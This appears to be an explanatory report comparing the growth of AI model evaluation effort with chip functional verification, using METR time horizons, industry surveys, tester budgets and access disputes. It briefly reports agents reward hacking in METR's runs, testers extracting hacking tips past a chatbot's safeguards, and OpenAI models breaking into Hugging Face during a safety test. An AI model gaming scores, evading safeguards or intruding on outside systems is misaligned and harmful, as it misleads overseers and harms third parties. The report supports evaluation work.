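# Must the effort of evaluating AI models grow with their capability, as chip verification effort did?

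## What would it mean for evaluation effort to grow with capability?

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. AI companies use evaluations when deciding whether to release a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at the time. Governments and outside researchers use them to judge how much risk such models carry. Evaluation effort is the money, computing, expert hours and calendar time this work takes. How much more effort each new model will need is an open question.

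Engineers check a chip's design before manufacture, a step called functional verification. As designs grew, this step came to take about half of project time. To ask whether AI evaluation is growing in the same way, we need to measure capability and decide which kind of effort to count.

### What an evaluation consists of

Testers start with a set of tasks, such as writing a function or training a small classifier. They turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it act over many steps. The agent attempts each task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. People or software grade the rollouts, and someone writes a judgement of what the grades mean.

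*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates a model. Staff first get access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the software that manages its tools and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and limit the time and text each run may use. Afterwards, software flags suspicious runs and several people review them for reward hacks, in which the agent got the score without doing the task. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

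The written judgement can be the hardest part for outsiders to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got METR's main conclusions without most of the support for them.

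Three kinds of organisation evaluate AI models: developers, government bodies and outside testers. Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also build testing tools. METR, an outside tester, moved its tests to the institute's open-source framework, Inspect, when it released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Outside testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

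### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of frontier capability. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. These timed attempts are called human baselines.

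Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In a form equivalent to the one that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write down, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \, \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as $t$ grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average $\beta$ of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

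For example, METR gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On a task of exactly that length, the two times are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and $p$ is 50%. With the average slope, the curve gives a success rate of about 67% for a one-hour task, about 25% for an eight-hour task, and 80% for a task of about 28 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio in the 2025 paper.

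The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

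The 2025 paper put the doubling time of the horizon at about seven months over 2019 to 2025. With the larger task set of January 2026, METR measured 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, gives a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This figure is second-hand, but it is believable because it falls between METR's two January figures. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in twelve months.

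### Saturation and adequate evaluation

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer shows how capable they are. METR's tasks were close to saturated in early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The newest models were passing most of them. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and there is little data for estimating that length when the model rarely fails.

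This made the estimates much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks.

Whether such a wide interval matters depends on the decision. In this report, an evaluation is adequate if it can support a stated decision, such as a release, at a stated level of confidence. The Opus 4.6 result was adequate for deciding whether to treat the model as able to do several hours of software work, but it didn't help decide whether the model could do a full week's work.

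### Why human task time is an imperfect measure

Estimates of a model's time horizon depend on the task set. METR raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 after it revised its tasks, although the model had not changed. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain, and for most of the longest tasks METR had only estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how that uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

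A bigger problem is that human time tracks difficulty for AI better for some tasks than for others. In a note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa of METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Kwa also noted that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on a set of paid software jobs, a result Kwa could not explain. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

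METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, and software can usually grade the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The November update does include some open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

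The time horizon is still a reasonable measure of capability on well-specified software work, but a poor measure of capability in general.

### Effort as a power of capability

A simple formula makes the question precise:

$$E = k \times C^{a}$$

$E$ is the effort that adequate evaluation needs, $C$ is capability, and $k$ is a constant that sets the starting level. The disagreement is about the scaling exponent $a$. If $a$ is 0, effort stays fixed as capability grows, and if $a$ is 1, effort rises in proportion to capability. The table shows what three values of $a$ imply, using the time horizon as $C$ and assuming it doubles every 3.6 months.

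| Scaling exponent $a$ | Effort after capability rises 10× (about one year) | Effort after capability rises 100× (about two years) | Time for effort to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | never |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 10× | 7.2 months |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | 3.6 months |

An exponent of 0.5 looks mild over one year. Over two it turns a $10 million evaluation into a $100 million one.

Flaws in the time horizon affect this formula in different ways. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, only $k$ changes. An error that grows over time changes $a$. Suppose capability on messy real work rises only as the square root of the benchmark horizon. Effort that scales with an exponent of 0.5 against the benchmark then scales with an exponent of 1 against real work. Such an error is plausible, because Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026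 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal multiples of human time are unequal steps in difficulty, so $a$ may not be constant.

The effort testers actually put in can also be a misleading guide to $a$, because $E$ is the effort that adequate evaluation needs. A team that runs the same tests on every model will put in the same effort each time, even as the results support fewer and fewer decisions. Limited capacity can hold effort down too. METR cites it as a reason for not measuring every notable release, and its list of recent models without a published horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

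### Four claims about growing effort

People who say that evaluation effort is growing may mean any of four things:

- The total cost of evaluation rises.
- The cost rises as a share of development spending.
- Evaluation takes more expert hours.
- Evaluation takes more calendar time.

Each can be true while the others are false. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and $10 million on evaluating it, using 10,000 expert hours over four weeks. Its next model is ten times as capable and costs $5 billion. Evaluating it costs $30 million, mostly for computing. The evaluation still takes 10,000 expert hours, but it finishes in three weeks instead of four because more rollouts run side by side. Evaluation cost has tripled, which means it grew as capability raised to a power of about 0.48, but its share of development spending has fallen from 1% to 0.6%.

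If development spending grows as $C^{d}$, evaluation's share of it scales as $C^{a-d}$, so the share rises only when $a$ is larger than $d$. In the invented case, $d$ is about 0.70. For chips, the familiar figure of about half is verification's share of project time, so higher evaluation spending would not by itself show that AI was repeating the chip industry's experience.

The hours experts spend on evaluation can rise while its total cost falls. This could happen if computing gets cheaper while the tests shift towards work that software can't grade, like the evaluation designs that METR's staff had to assess.

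A test could cost the same as last year's and still take more calendar time. A developer with enough computers can run ten times as many rollouts in the same week, but it can't run the steps within one rollout in parallel, because METR chooses tasks that don't split into independent pieces. Debugging a complex system is a typical case, since each fix exposes the next fault. More computers won't speed up human review or the repair of broken tasks either.

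There are three main answers. One is that effort has to grow, because more capable models can do longer and more varied tasks, and the tests have to cover them. Another is that effort can stay roughly fixed if testers sample from the possible tasks, reuse old tests and hand more of the work to AI systems. The third is that it depends on what the evaluation has to show. A few successful rollouts can show that a model is able to do a task. Showing that it is unable to requires an upper bound, which is evidence that its capability is no higher than a stated level. A few failed rollouts are not enough for this, because the model may have failed only because testers chose the wrong tools or gave it too little time.

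## What happened to verification effort as chips grew?

People who expect evaluation effort to keep growing can point to the chip industry. A factory can't edit a finished chip, so a serious fault means a respin, in which engineers correct the design and the factory makes the chip again. To catch such faults before manufacture, engineers compare the design with its specification, a process called functional verification.

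In principle, checking a chip gets harder much faster than the chip grows. Yet companies' verification effort grew far more slowly than transistor counts. The results mostly held steady for about ten years but have become much worse since 2020.

### Why checking can outgrow the design

A chip stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Its state is the full set of stored values at one moment, and what it does next depends on its state and its inputs. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so a chip with $n$ bits has $2^n$ of them. Doubling the number of bits squares the number of states:

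$$2^{2n} = (2^n)^2$$

A 4-bit counter has 16 states, and an engineer could check by hand that it moves correctly from each one to the next. Adding a second, identical counter doubles the circuit to 8 bits, and the pair has 256 states. If the counters work independently, the engineer can check them separately, with 32 checks. But if each counter can reset the other, a fault might appear only when the first holds 15 and the second holds 9, so the engineer has to consider all 256 combinations, 16 times as many as for one counter.

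Checking every state soon becomes impractical. With 64 bits there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ states, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need 585 years. With 128 bits it would need about $10^{22}$ years. IBM's POWER5 processor, from 2004, had 1.92 megabytes of shared cache memory. The number of possible states of that memory alone has more than four million digits.

This count overstates the difficulty, because many of the states don't need separate checks. In the talk *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*, IBM engineer Baumgartner (2008) considered whether each way chipmakers used their extra transistors made checking harder. Larger memories usually added little difficulty, because engineers can reason about a memory in general terms instead of cell by cell. Extra copies of a processor core didn't make the core harder to check, although the traffic between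 the copies could add difficulty.

Wider arithmetic was harder to verify. To prove that a unit for 64-bit floating-point numbers worked, engineers split the problem into about 585 cases, and their software could handle each one. For 128-bit numbers there were about 1,244 cases, and the same technique couldn't handle any of them. The difficulty of checking a chip therefore depends on how its parts compute and interact, so transistor count is only a rough guide to it.

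### What engineers do instead of checking every state

Most verification is simulation. Engineers run a software model of the design, feed it inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Nobody could write enough tests by hand, so programs generate random inputs within set rules, and other tools record which parts of the design the tests have reached. Simulation only samples the design's possible states, so it misses any fault in a state that no test reaches.

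Formal proof can cover every state a block of the design can reach without listing each one. One method is induction. If the block starts in a good state and no step from a good state leads to a bad one, it can never reach a bad state. Baumgartner notes that such methods run out of capacity on large designs, so engineers mostly use them on single blocks or narrow properties.

In emulation, engineers load the design into special hardware that runs it much faster than a software simulation can. This lets them test the chip together with the software it will run. Foster explained in *Trends in Functional Verification* that emulation became necessary because processor speeds, which had been making simulation faster, levelled off while designs kept growing. In 2016, 24% of projects used emulation, and about 30% used prototypes built from reprogrammable chips.

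Foster also pointed out that many techniques that work on single blocks don't scale to a whole chip. This is a serious gap, because the interactions between blocks show up in whole-chip tests.

According to Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020), verification engineers spent 41% of their time on debugging, which includes finding out why tests fail, compared with 24% on creating tests and running simulations. Debugging time is also hard to plan for because it varies so much between projects.

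### What the industry surveys found

Most of the figures on verification effort come from one series of surveys. Siemens EDA, which sells chip design and verification software, commissions them from Wilson Research Group about every two years. Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief scientist for verification, writes up the results. Many of the questions have the same wording as in two earlier surveys, which Collett International Research ran in 2002 and 2004.

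To reduce bias, Foster made the 2016 survey double-blind and left the company's own customer list out of the sample. It had 1,738 eligible participants from around the world. The latest survey, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), was smaller, with 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects, meaning chips whose circuits are fixed at the factory, and 284 worked on FPGAs, which engineers can reprogram after manufacture.

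The best-known result is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version can go into production unchanged. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts the rate at 30% to 33% in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, except for 26% in 2018. The rate then fell to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, as Flaherty reported in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Foster's post for Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, puts it at 5% in 2026.

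Five per cent of 320 is 16 projects. If the participants were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 8%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall from 14%.

The bigger worry is that the sample changed. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, participants up to 2022 came from industry lists, including the membership of the company's own training site, Verification Academy. From 2024, a commercial provider recruited them and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. But its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still describes recruitment from industry lists.

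The change in method can't account for the whole decline, though, because it affects only the step from 24% to 14%. The figure also fell from 32% to 24% under the old method and from 14% to 5% under the new one. The mix of participants may still have shifted within each period. The 2026 survey had particularly strong participation from projects on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the harder chips to verify.

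Verification's share of project time has moved much less. It was 56% in 2012, 53% in 2018, 56% in 2020 and roughly half in 2026. Foster has published both 46% and 49% for 2007. These are averages over very different projects. A team that mostly assembles existing blocks may spend less than a fifth of its time on verification, while a team designing new ones may spend more than four-fifths.

Many verification papers give a higher figure, 70% of project effort. In Siemens EDA's *Part 5* (2013), Foster wrote that no credible references supported it. Foster also avoided asking participants directly how much effort they spent, because they had all read that figure and might repeat it.

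Staffing is a more direct measure of effort than the share of time. In 2007 the average project had 7.8 designers and 4.8 verification engineers at its peak. By 2014 it had 10.1 designers and 11.0 verification engineers, and the numbers then changed little until 2020. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, puts average growth since 2007 at 6.2% a year for verification engineers and 2.7% for designers. Projects now average about one verification engineer per designer, but processor projects can have five. SIA's *2001 Design* (2001), part of an industry roadmap, had already reported twice as many verification engineers as designers on microprocessor projects.

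Designers also spent 46% of their time on verification in 2007 and 47% in 2020. If we add that time to the verification engineers' work, verification took the equivalent of about 8.4 out of 12.6 full-time people in 2007 (67%) and 16.2 out of 21.7 in 2020 (75%). The calculation is rough because it uses peak team sizes, but it suggests that 70% is a reasonable guess for verification's share of engineering labour, although that figure is too high for its share of project time.

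### Did effort grow in proportion to transistor count?

The table shows verification's share of project time alongside staffing, total design cost and transistor count, because cost can rise even when that share stays steady.

The cost figures are estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), reported in BCG and SIA's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022). They cover both software and hardware for a complex chip on the newest manufacturing process in volume production at the time. The transistor column is based on the assumption that counts double every two years.

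| Year | Verification's share of project time | Verification engineers per project | Total design cost (IBS) | Transistors per chip (2007 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46–49% | 4.8 | $29 million | 1 |
| 2012 | 56% | 8.4 | $70 million | 6 |
| 2014 | 56–57% | 11.0 | $106 million | 11 |
| 2016 | 54–55% | 11.6 | $106 million | 23 |
| 2018 | 53% | 11.0 | $298 million | 45 |
| 2020 | 56% | 11.4 | $542 million | 91 |

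Actual chips have kept close to that pace. POWER5 had 276 million transistors in 2004. AMD's MI455X, a current AI accelerator, has 320 billion spread over 12 logic dies, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*. Between those two chips, the transistor count doubled about every 2.2 years.

From 2007 to 2020, transistor counts rose about 91-fold and the number of verification engineers per project rose 2.4-fold. If the number of engineers $E$ scales with transistor count $C$ as $E = k \times C^{a}$, the exponent $a$ is about 0.2. This is probably too low, because the average chip in the surveys grew more slowly than the largest chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* notes that the share of surveyed designs with fewer than 500,000 gates, the basic units of logic, rose from 18% in 2014 to 29% in 2018.

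A fairer test compares small and large chips from the same year. In Foster's 2020 survey, projects with fewer than 1 million gates averaged 4.72 verification engineers at their peak, while those with more than 80 million gates averaged 17.63. The larger designs had at least 80 times as many gates but only 3.7 times as many verification engineers, so headcount scaled as gate count to the power of 0.3 or less. Larger projects may also take longer, which headcounts don't capture. Even if they took three times as long, the exponent for total effort would only be about 0.55.

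Headcounts also leave out computing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, Nick Ilyadis of the chip company Achronix explains that bigger designs need more and larger servers because they take longer to simulate and need more test cases. Spending is a better measure because it includes computing, but the figures are less reliable. IBS estimates that design cost rose almost 19-fold between 2006 and 2020, while transistor counts would have risen 128-fold. If verification kept a constant share of design cost, its cost grew as transistor count to the power of about 0.6.

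IBS's figures may well be too high. Semiconductor Engineering points out that IBS cut its estimate for 16-nanometre designs from about $310 million to $106 million between 2014 and 2018. A similar cut would lower the 2020 figure from $542 million to around $280 million and the exponent to about 0.5. The estimates also assume that a company designs everything from scratch, which no company does.

Verification's share of design cost depends heavily on whether software is counted. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, reports IBS's estimate that verification accounts for about $154 million of the $725 million for a chip on the latest process, or 21%. Software accounts for another $314 million, and excluding it raises verification's share to 37%. Neither figure is close to verification's share of project time.

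None of these exponents is close to 1. Semiconductor Engineering says that history has disproved a claim by some people in the industry that the cost of verification rises with the square of design size, an exponent of 2. Siemens EDA's *Out of the verification crisis* says that the complexity of verification grows significantly faster than transistor counts. That could be true even though effort grew more slowly, because engineers don't try to check all of the complexity. Companies also slowed the growth in effort by reusing blocks they had already checked and describing designs in higher-level languages.

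The low exponent is more reassuring because large chips didn't have more faults than small ones. Foster (2015), in *Smaller designs face greater risk of respins*, found that 34% of designs with more than 80 million gates succeeded first time in 2014, compared with 27% of those with fewer than 5 million. Teams on small projects used fewer of the industry's standard verification techniques, which Foster suggested was one reason for the gap.

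For a decade, verification effort grew much more slowly than the chips did, and in most surveys about a third of projects still succeeded the first time. The industry's experience up to 2020 is better evidence that effort grows as chip size raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.6 than that it grows in proportion to size. But the success rate was never high, so this level of effort was adequate for deciding to manufacture a first version only if the company could afford to make a second.

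### Why results got worse after 2020

First-silicon success has fallen by more than four-fifths since 2020, and there is little sign that verification effort rose in response. Verification still takes about half of project time. The growth rates from the 2022 survey imply about 12 verification engineers per project in that year, hardly more than in 2020. Effort may have grown too slowly for too long, so that more faults now reach first silicon.

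The surveys can't establish that. Foster writes that the 2026 data don't support any single explanation, such as larger designs or a shortage of engineers. Foster thinks engineers must now verify a wider range of things. Chips now contain many processors, depend heavily on software, and have to meet safety and security requirements that older designs often didn't have. Participants in the 2026 survey blamed respins on firmware, power and security problems as well as ordinary logic errors. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail even when every block passes its own checks, because the fault only appears when the parts work together. The two counters had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

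Other explanations concern who designs chips and how quickly. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the decline was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Matt Graham of Cadence, a competitor of Siemens EDA, said that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. If that is common, effort per chip may have fallen at some companies even as their total effort rose.

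First-silicon success is also an imperfect measure of functional verification. Engineers may need a respin because a signal arrives too late or an analogue circuit needs tuning, even if the logic is correct. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* reports that logic faults became a less common cause of respins between 2012 and 2018. Functional verification may therefore have improved over those years, even though first-silicon success was lower in 2018 because of other problems, such as timing and power.

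A respin also doesn't mean that a fault reached customers. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another seller of chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has budgeted for several versions has less reason to make the first one perfect and may deliberately spend less on checking it.

The FPGA results are a better guide to faults that escaped testing altogether, because FPGA teams were asked about significant bugs that reached production. The share of projects with at least one such bug rose from 78% in 2016 to 83% in 2020 and 87% in 2024. These results worsened much less than first-silicon success did, but planned respins can't explain the change.

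Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in reporting bad results. Flaherty's article on the 14% figure also covered the company's new AI-based verification tools. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the company's explanations, especially when they conclude that better tools are needed, but a weaker reason to doubt its figures, since the results it published barely changed over ten years.

If Foster is right about scope, transistor count doesn't capture much of what makes a modern chip hard to verify. In the formula, a new requirement such as security raises $k$, the starting level, so chips of every size need more checking. AI evaluation could likewise take more effort if developers had to test for a new kind of risk, even if their models' time horizon stayed the same.

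## How much is spent on evaluating frontier models, and how much time is allowed?

One long series of surveys tracks verification effort for chips, but the clearest figures for AI evaluation are the budgets of government testers, which are small next to the cost of building a frontier model. Some outside testers say they now get less time before each release. These budgets and time limits don't show how much evaluation is needed, because funders set the budgets and developers decide how long testers get with a model.

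### What outside testers spend

The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the world's best-funded government testers, has a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports £360 million of government backing, which must cover several years, since it would last about five and a half at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. That would raise the annual budget by 45% if spread over four years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

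The £66 million pays for much more than testing. The institute also researches safeguards and ways to control AI systems, and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It employs over 100 technical staff, and salaries below senior leadership go up to £145,000. Even if 100 people all earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. But some of the cost of testing may not appear in the budget, because the institute has priority access to publicly funded computers.

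An earlier page from the AI Security Institute listed over 30 technical staff. By March 2026 the number had passed 100 and the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). If that growth took two years, the time horizon would have grown about 48-fold over the same period at METR's doubling time of 131 days, so staffing would have grown as the horizon to the power of 0.3. Chip verification teams grew at a similar rate relative to chip size, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the institute was new and still filling its first posts.

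The US counterpart is much smaller. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The Washington think tank IFP counts about $15 million for 2026 because the centre also had a $10 million loan spread over two years. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $1.85 billion from Congress, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

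The centre has problems with leadership as well as money. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and it still has no permanent leader.

METR depends on donations. It said in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main programmes (risk assessment, measuring capabilities, and monitoring AI systems) could use about $5 million in 2026. The total of about $15 million matches what the US centre has, but it is a fundraising target rather than a record of spending.

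These budgets leave out the developers' own evaluation teams, which probably do most of the testing. Developers can test a model throughout its training and have far more computing power than any outside tester.

### Evaluation as a share of development cost

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

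If the UK institute had spent £66 million a year from its launch in November 2023 to March 2026, the total would be about £160 million, or roughly £5 million ($7 million) for each of the 30 models. Seven million dollars is 0.7% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. This rough estimate includes all the institute's research and grants, so it overstates what the institute spends on testing a model. It also leaves out spending by the developer and every other tester, so it understates the total spent on evaluating each model.

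The institute's annual budget equals 8.8% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If the budget stayed the same while training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would equal 3.7% of the cost of the largest run after one year and 1.5% after two. The trend in training costs is from 2024 and may have changed since, but the budget's share would fall quickly even if costs grew at half that pace.

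A developer may spend ten times as much on training without creating ten times as much to test, so a fall in testing's share of spending wouldn't prove that testing was getting worse.

These percentages do not show that AI companies neglect testing compared with the chip industry, which spends half of project time on verification. The chip figure is the share of time that a company spends checking its own design, whereas the percentages above compare an outside body's money with a developer's. Even a developer's own spending would be hard to compare, because so much of it goes on computers. For a few models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues put hardware at 47–67% of development cost, research and development staff at 29–49%, and energy at 2–6%. If a developer copied the chip industry and devoted half its staff costs to evaluation, those salaries would be only about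 15–25% of development cost.

The two industries also count different work as testing. Chip companies include debugging in verification. When an AI model helps with dangerous requests during testing, its developer may retrain it or add a filter, but is more likely to call that work development. The closest match to the chip figure would be the share of a developer's staff time spent testing models and fixing the problems found.

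### How long testers get

A recent delay at Anthropic shows how much the definition matters. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It will use the time to build better protections, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A chip company would probably count much of that time as verification, but six weeks overstates how long testing takes because most of the work is repair.

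In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. METR's standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a tester with only a few days would have to run fewer tasks, repeat them less often or skip some of the manual review.

The number of days can also overstate how much testing is possible. According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it. Suppose five testers each need 1,000 rollouts and their shared connection allows 500 a day. Each tester can do 100 a day and needs ten days to finish. A tester with sole use of the connection would need two days. The developer could also get all five testers finished in two days, without delaying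 the release, by raising the limit to 2,500 rollouts a day.

The article doesn't name the models or developers, so it is hard to tell how common such short windows are. Testers also have a reason to keep quiet about short windows. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary. Chan thought this led to both short windows and limited access.

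Some useful testing is quick. The UK institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star. But that was the time taken to find one way past the safeguards, and finding the others or checking that a repair has worked could take much longer. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April, though testing could have begun before the announcement.

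Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal testing, so release is no longer the important barrier. For example, OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, more time before release would only partly help, and testers need access much earlier.

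Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Testers who already work inside a company can prepare their tools and tasks before a model is finished, so they should get more done in a short testing period. Anthropic also plans to try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train new ones.

### Who decides what testers can see

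More money and time help testers little if they can't get access to the model. In Britain, developers provide models voluntarily, and DSIT says the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, hadn't ruled out legislation.

Those agreements didn't guarantee access. In September Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release evaluations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month Stan reported that the US government wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did (2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

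*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that by mid-October the White House had dropped its request that developers not share unreleased models with the institute. Narayan said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute's ability to test a leading model before release had therefore come into doubt and recovered within about five weeks, for reasons unrelated to its budget or its staff's skill.

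Testers may also learn little about how a developer made the model they are testing. The Star reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute receive no information about how leading models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts may be partly right if developers describe their general methods but withhold training details.

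Governments publish little that would help outsiders judge their evaluations. The British government told Parliament in January that it gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US centre has stopped publishing its research. In September the White House still hadn't released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

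### Is evaluation underfunded?

A small budget may be enough for adequate evaluation, or it may force testers to leave important work undone. IFP estimated the cost of each job that the government's AI Action Plan gives the US centre. It put the total at $26 million a year for a limited version of the centre and $84 million for one that could do everything. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports a similar figure from Jay Obernolte, the congressman whose bill would establish the centre in law.

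| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The US centre's appropriation for 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, with one year's share of the loan |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited centre |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre |
| $88 million | The UK institute's current budget |
| Close to $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of what the US centre needs |

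Most of IFP's $84 million is for staff. It includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, enough for about 70 staff at IFP's full cost of $350,000 each. Another $13.7 million, enough for about 39, is for running evaluations and following developments in AI. Computing is 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million.

These estimates are good evidence that the centre can't do all its assigned work on $15 million, but weaker evidence of what adequate evaluation costs. IFP wants Congress to spend more, and it checked its staffing estimate against organisations such as the UK institute. If those organisations are short of staff too, that estimate will be too low.

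IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the centre could move staff from building tests to running them. METR's experience suggests otherwise, since its enlarged task set was soon nearly saturated. Tests for other risks, such as hidden backdoors, may last longer. But if most tests need replacing within a year or two, the centre would have to keep paying for new ones, and $84 million might not be enough.

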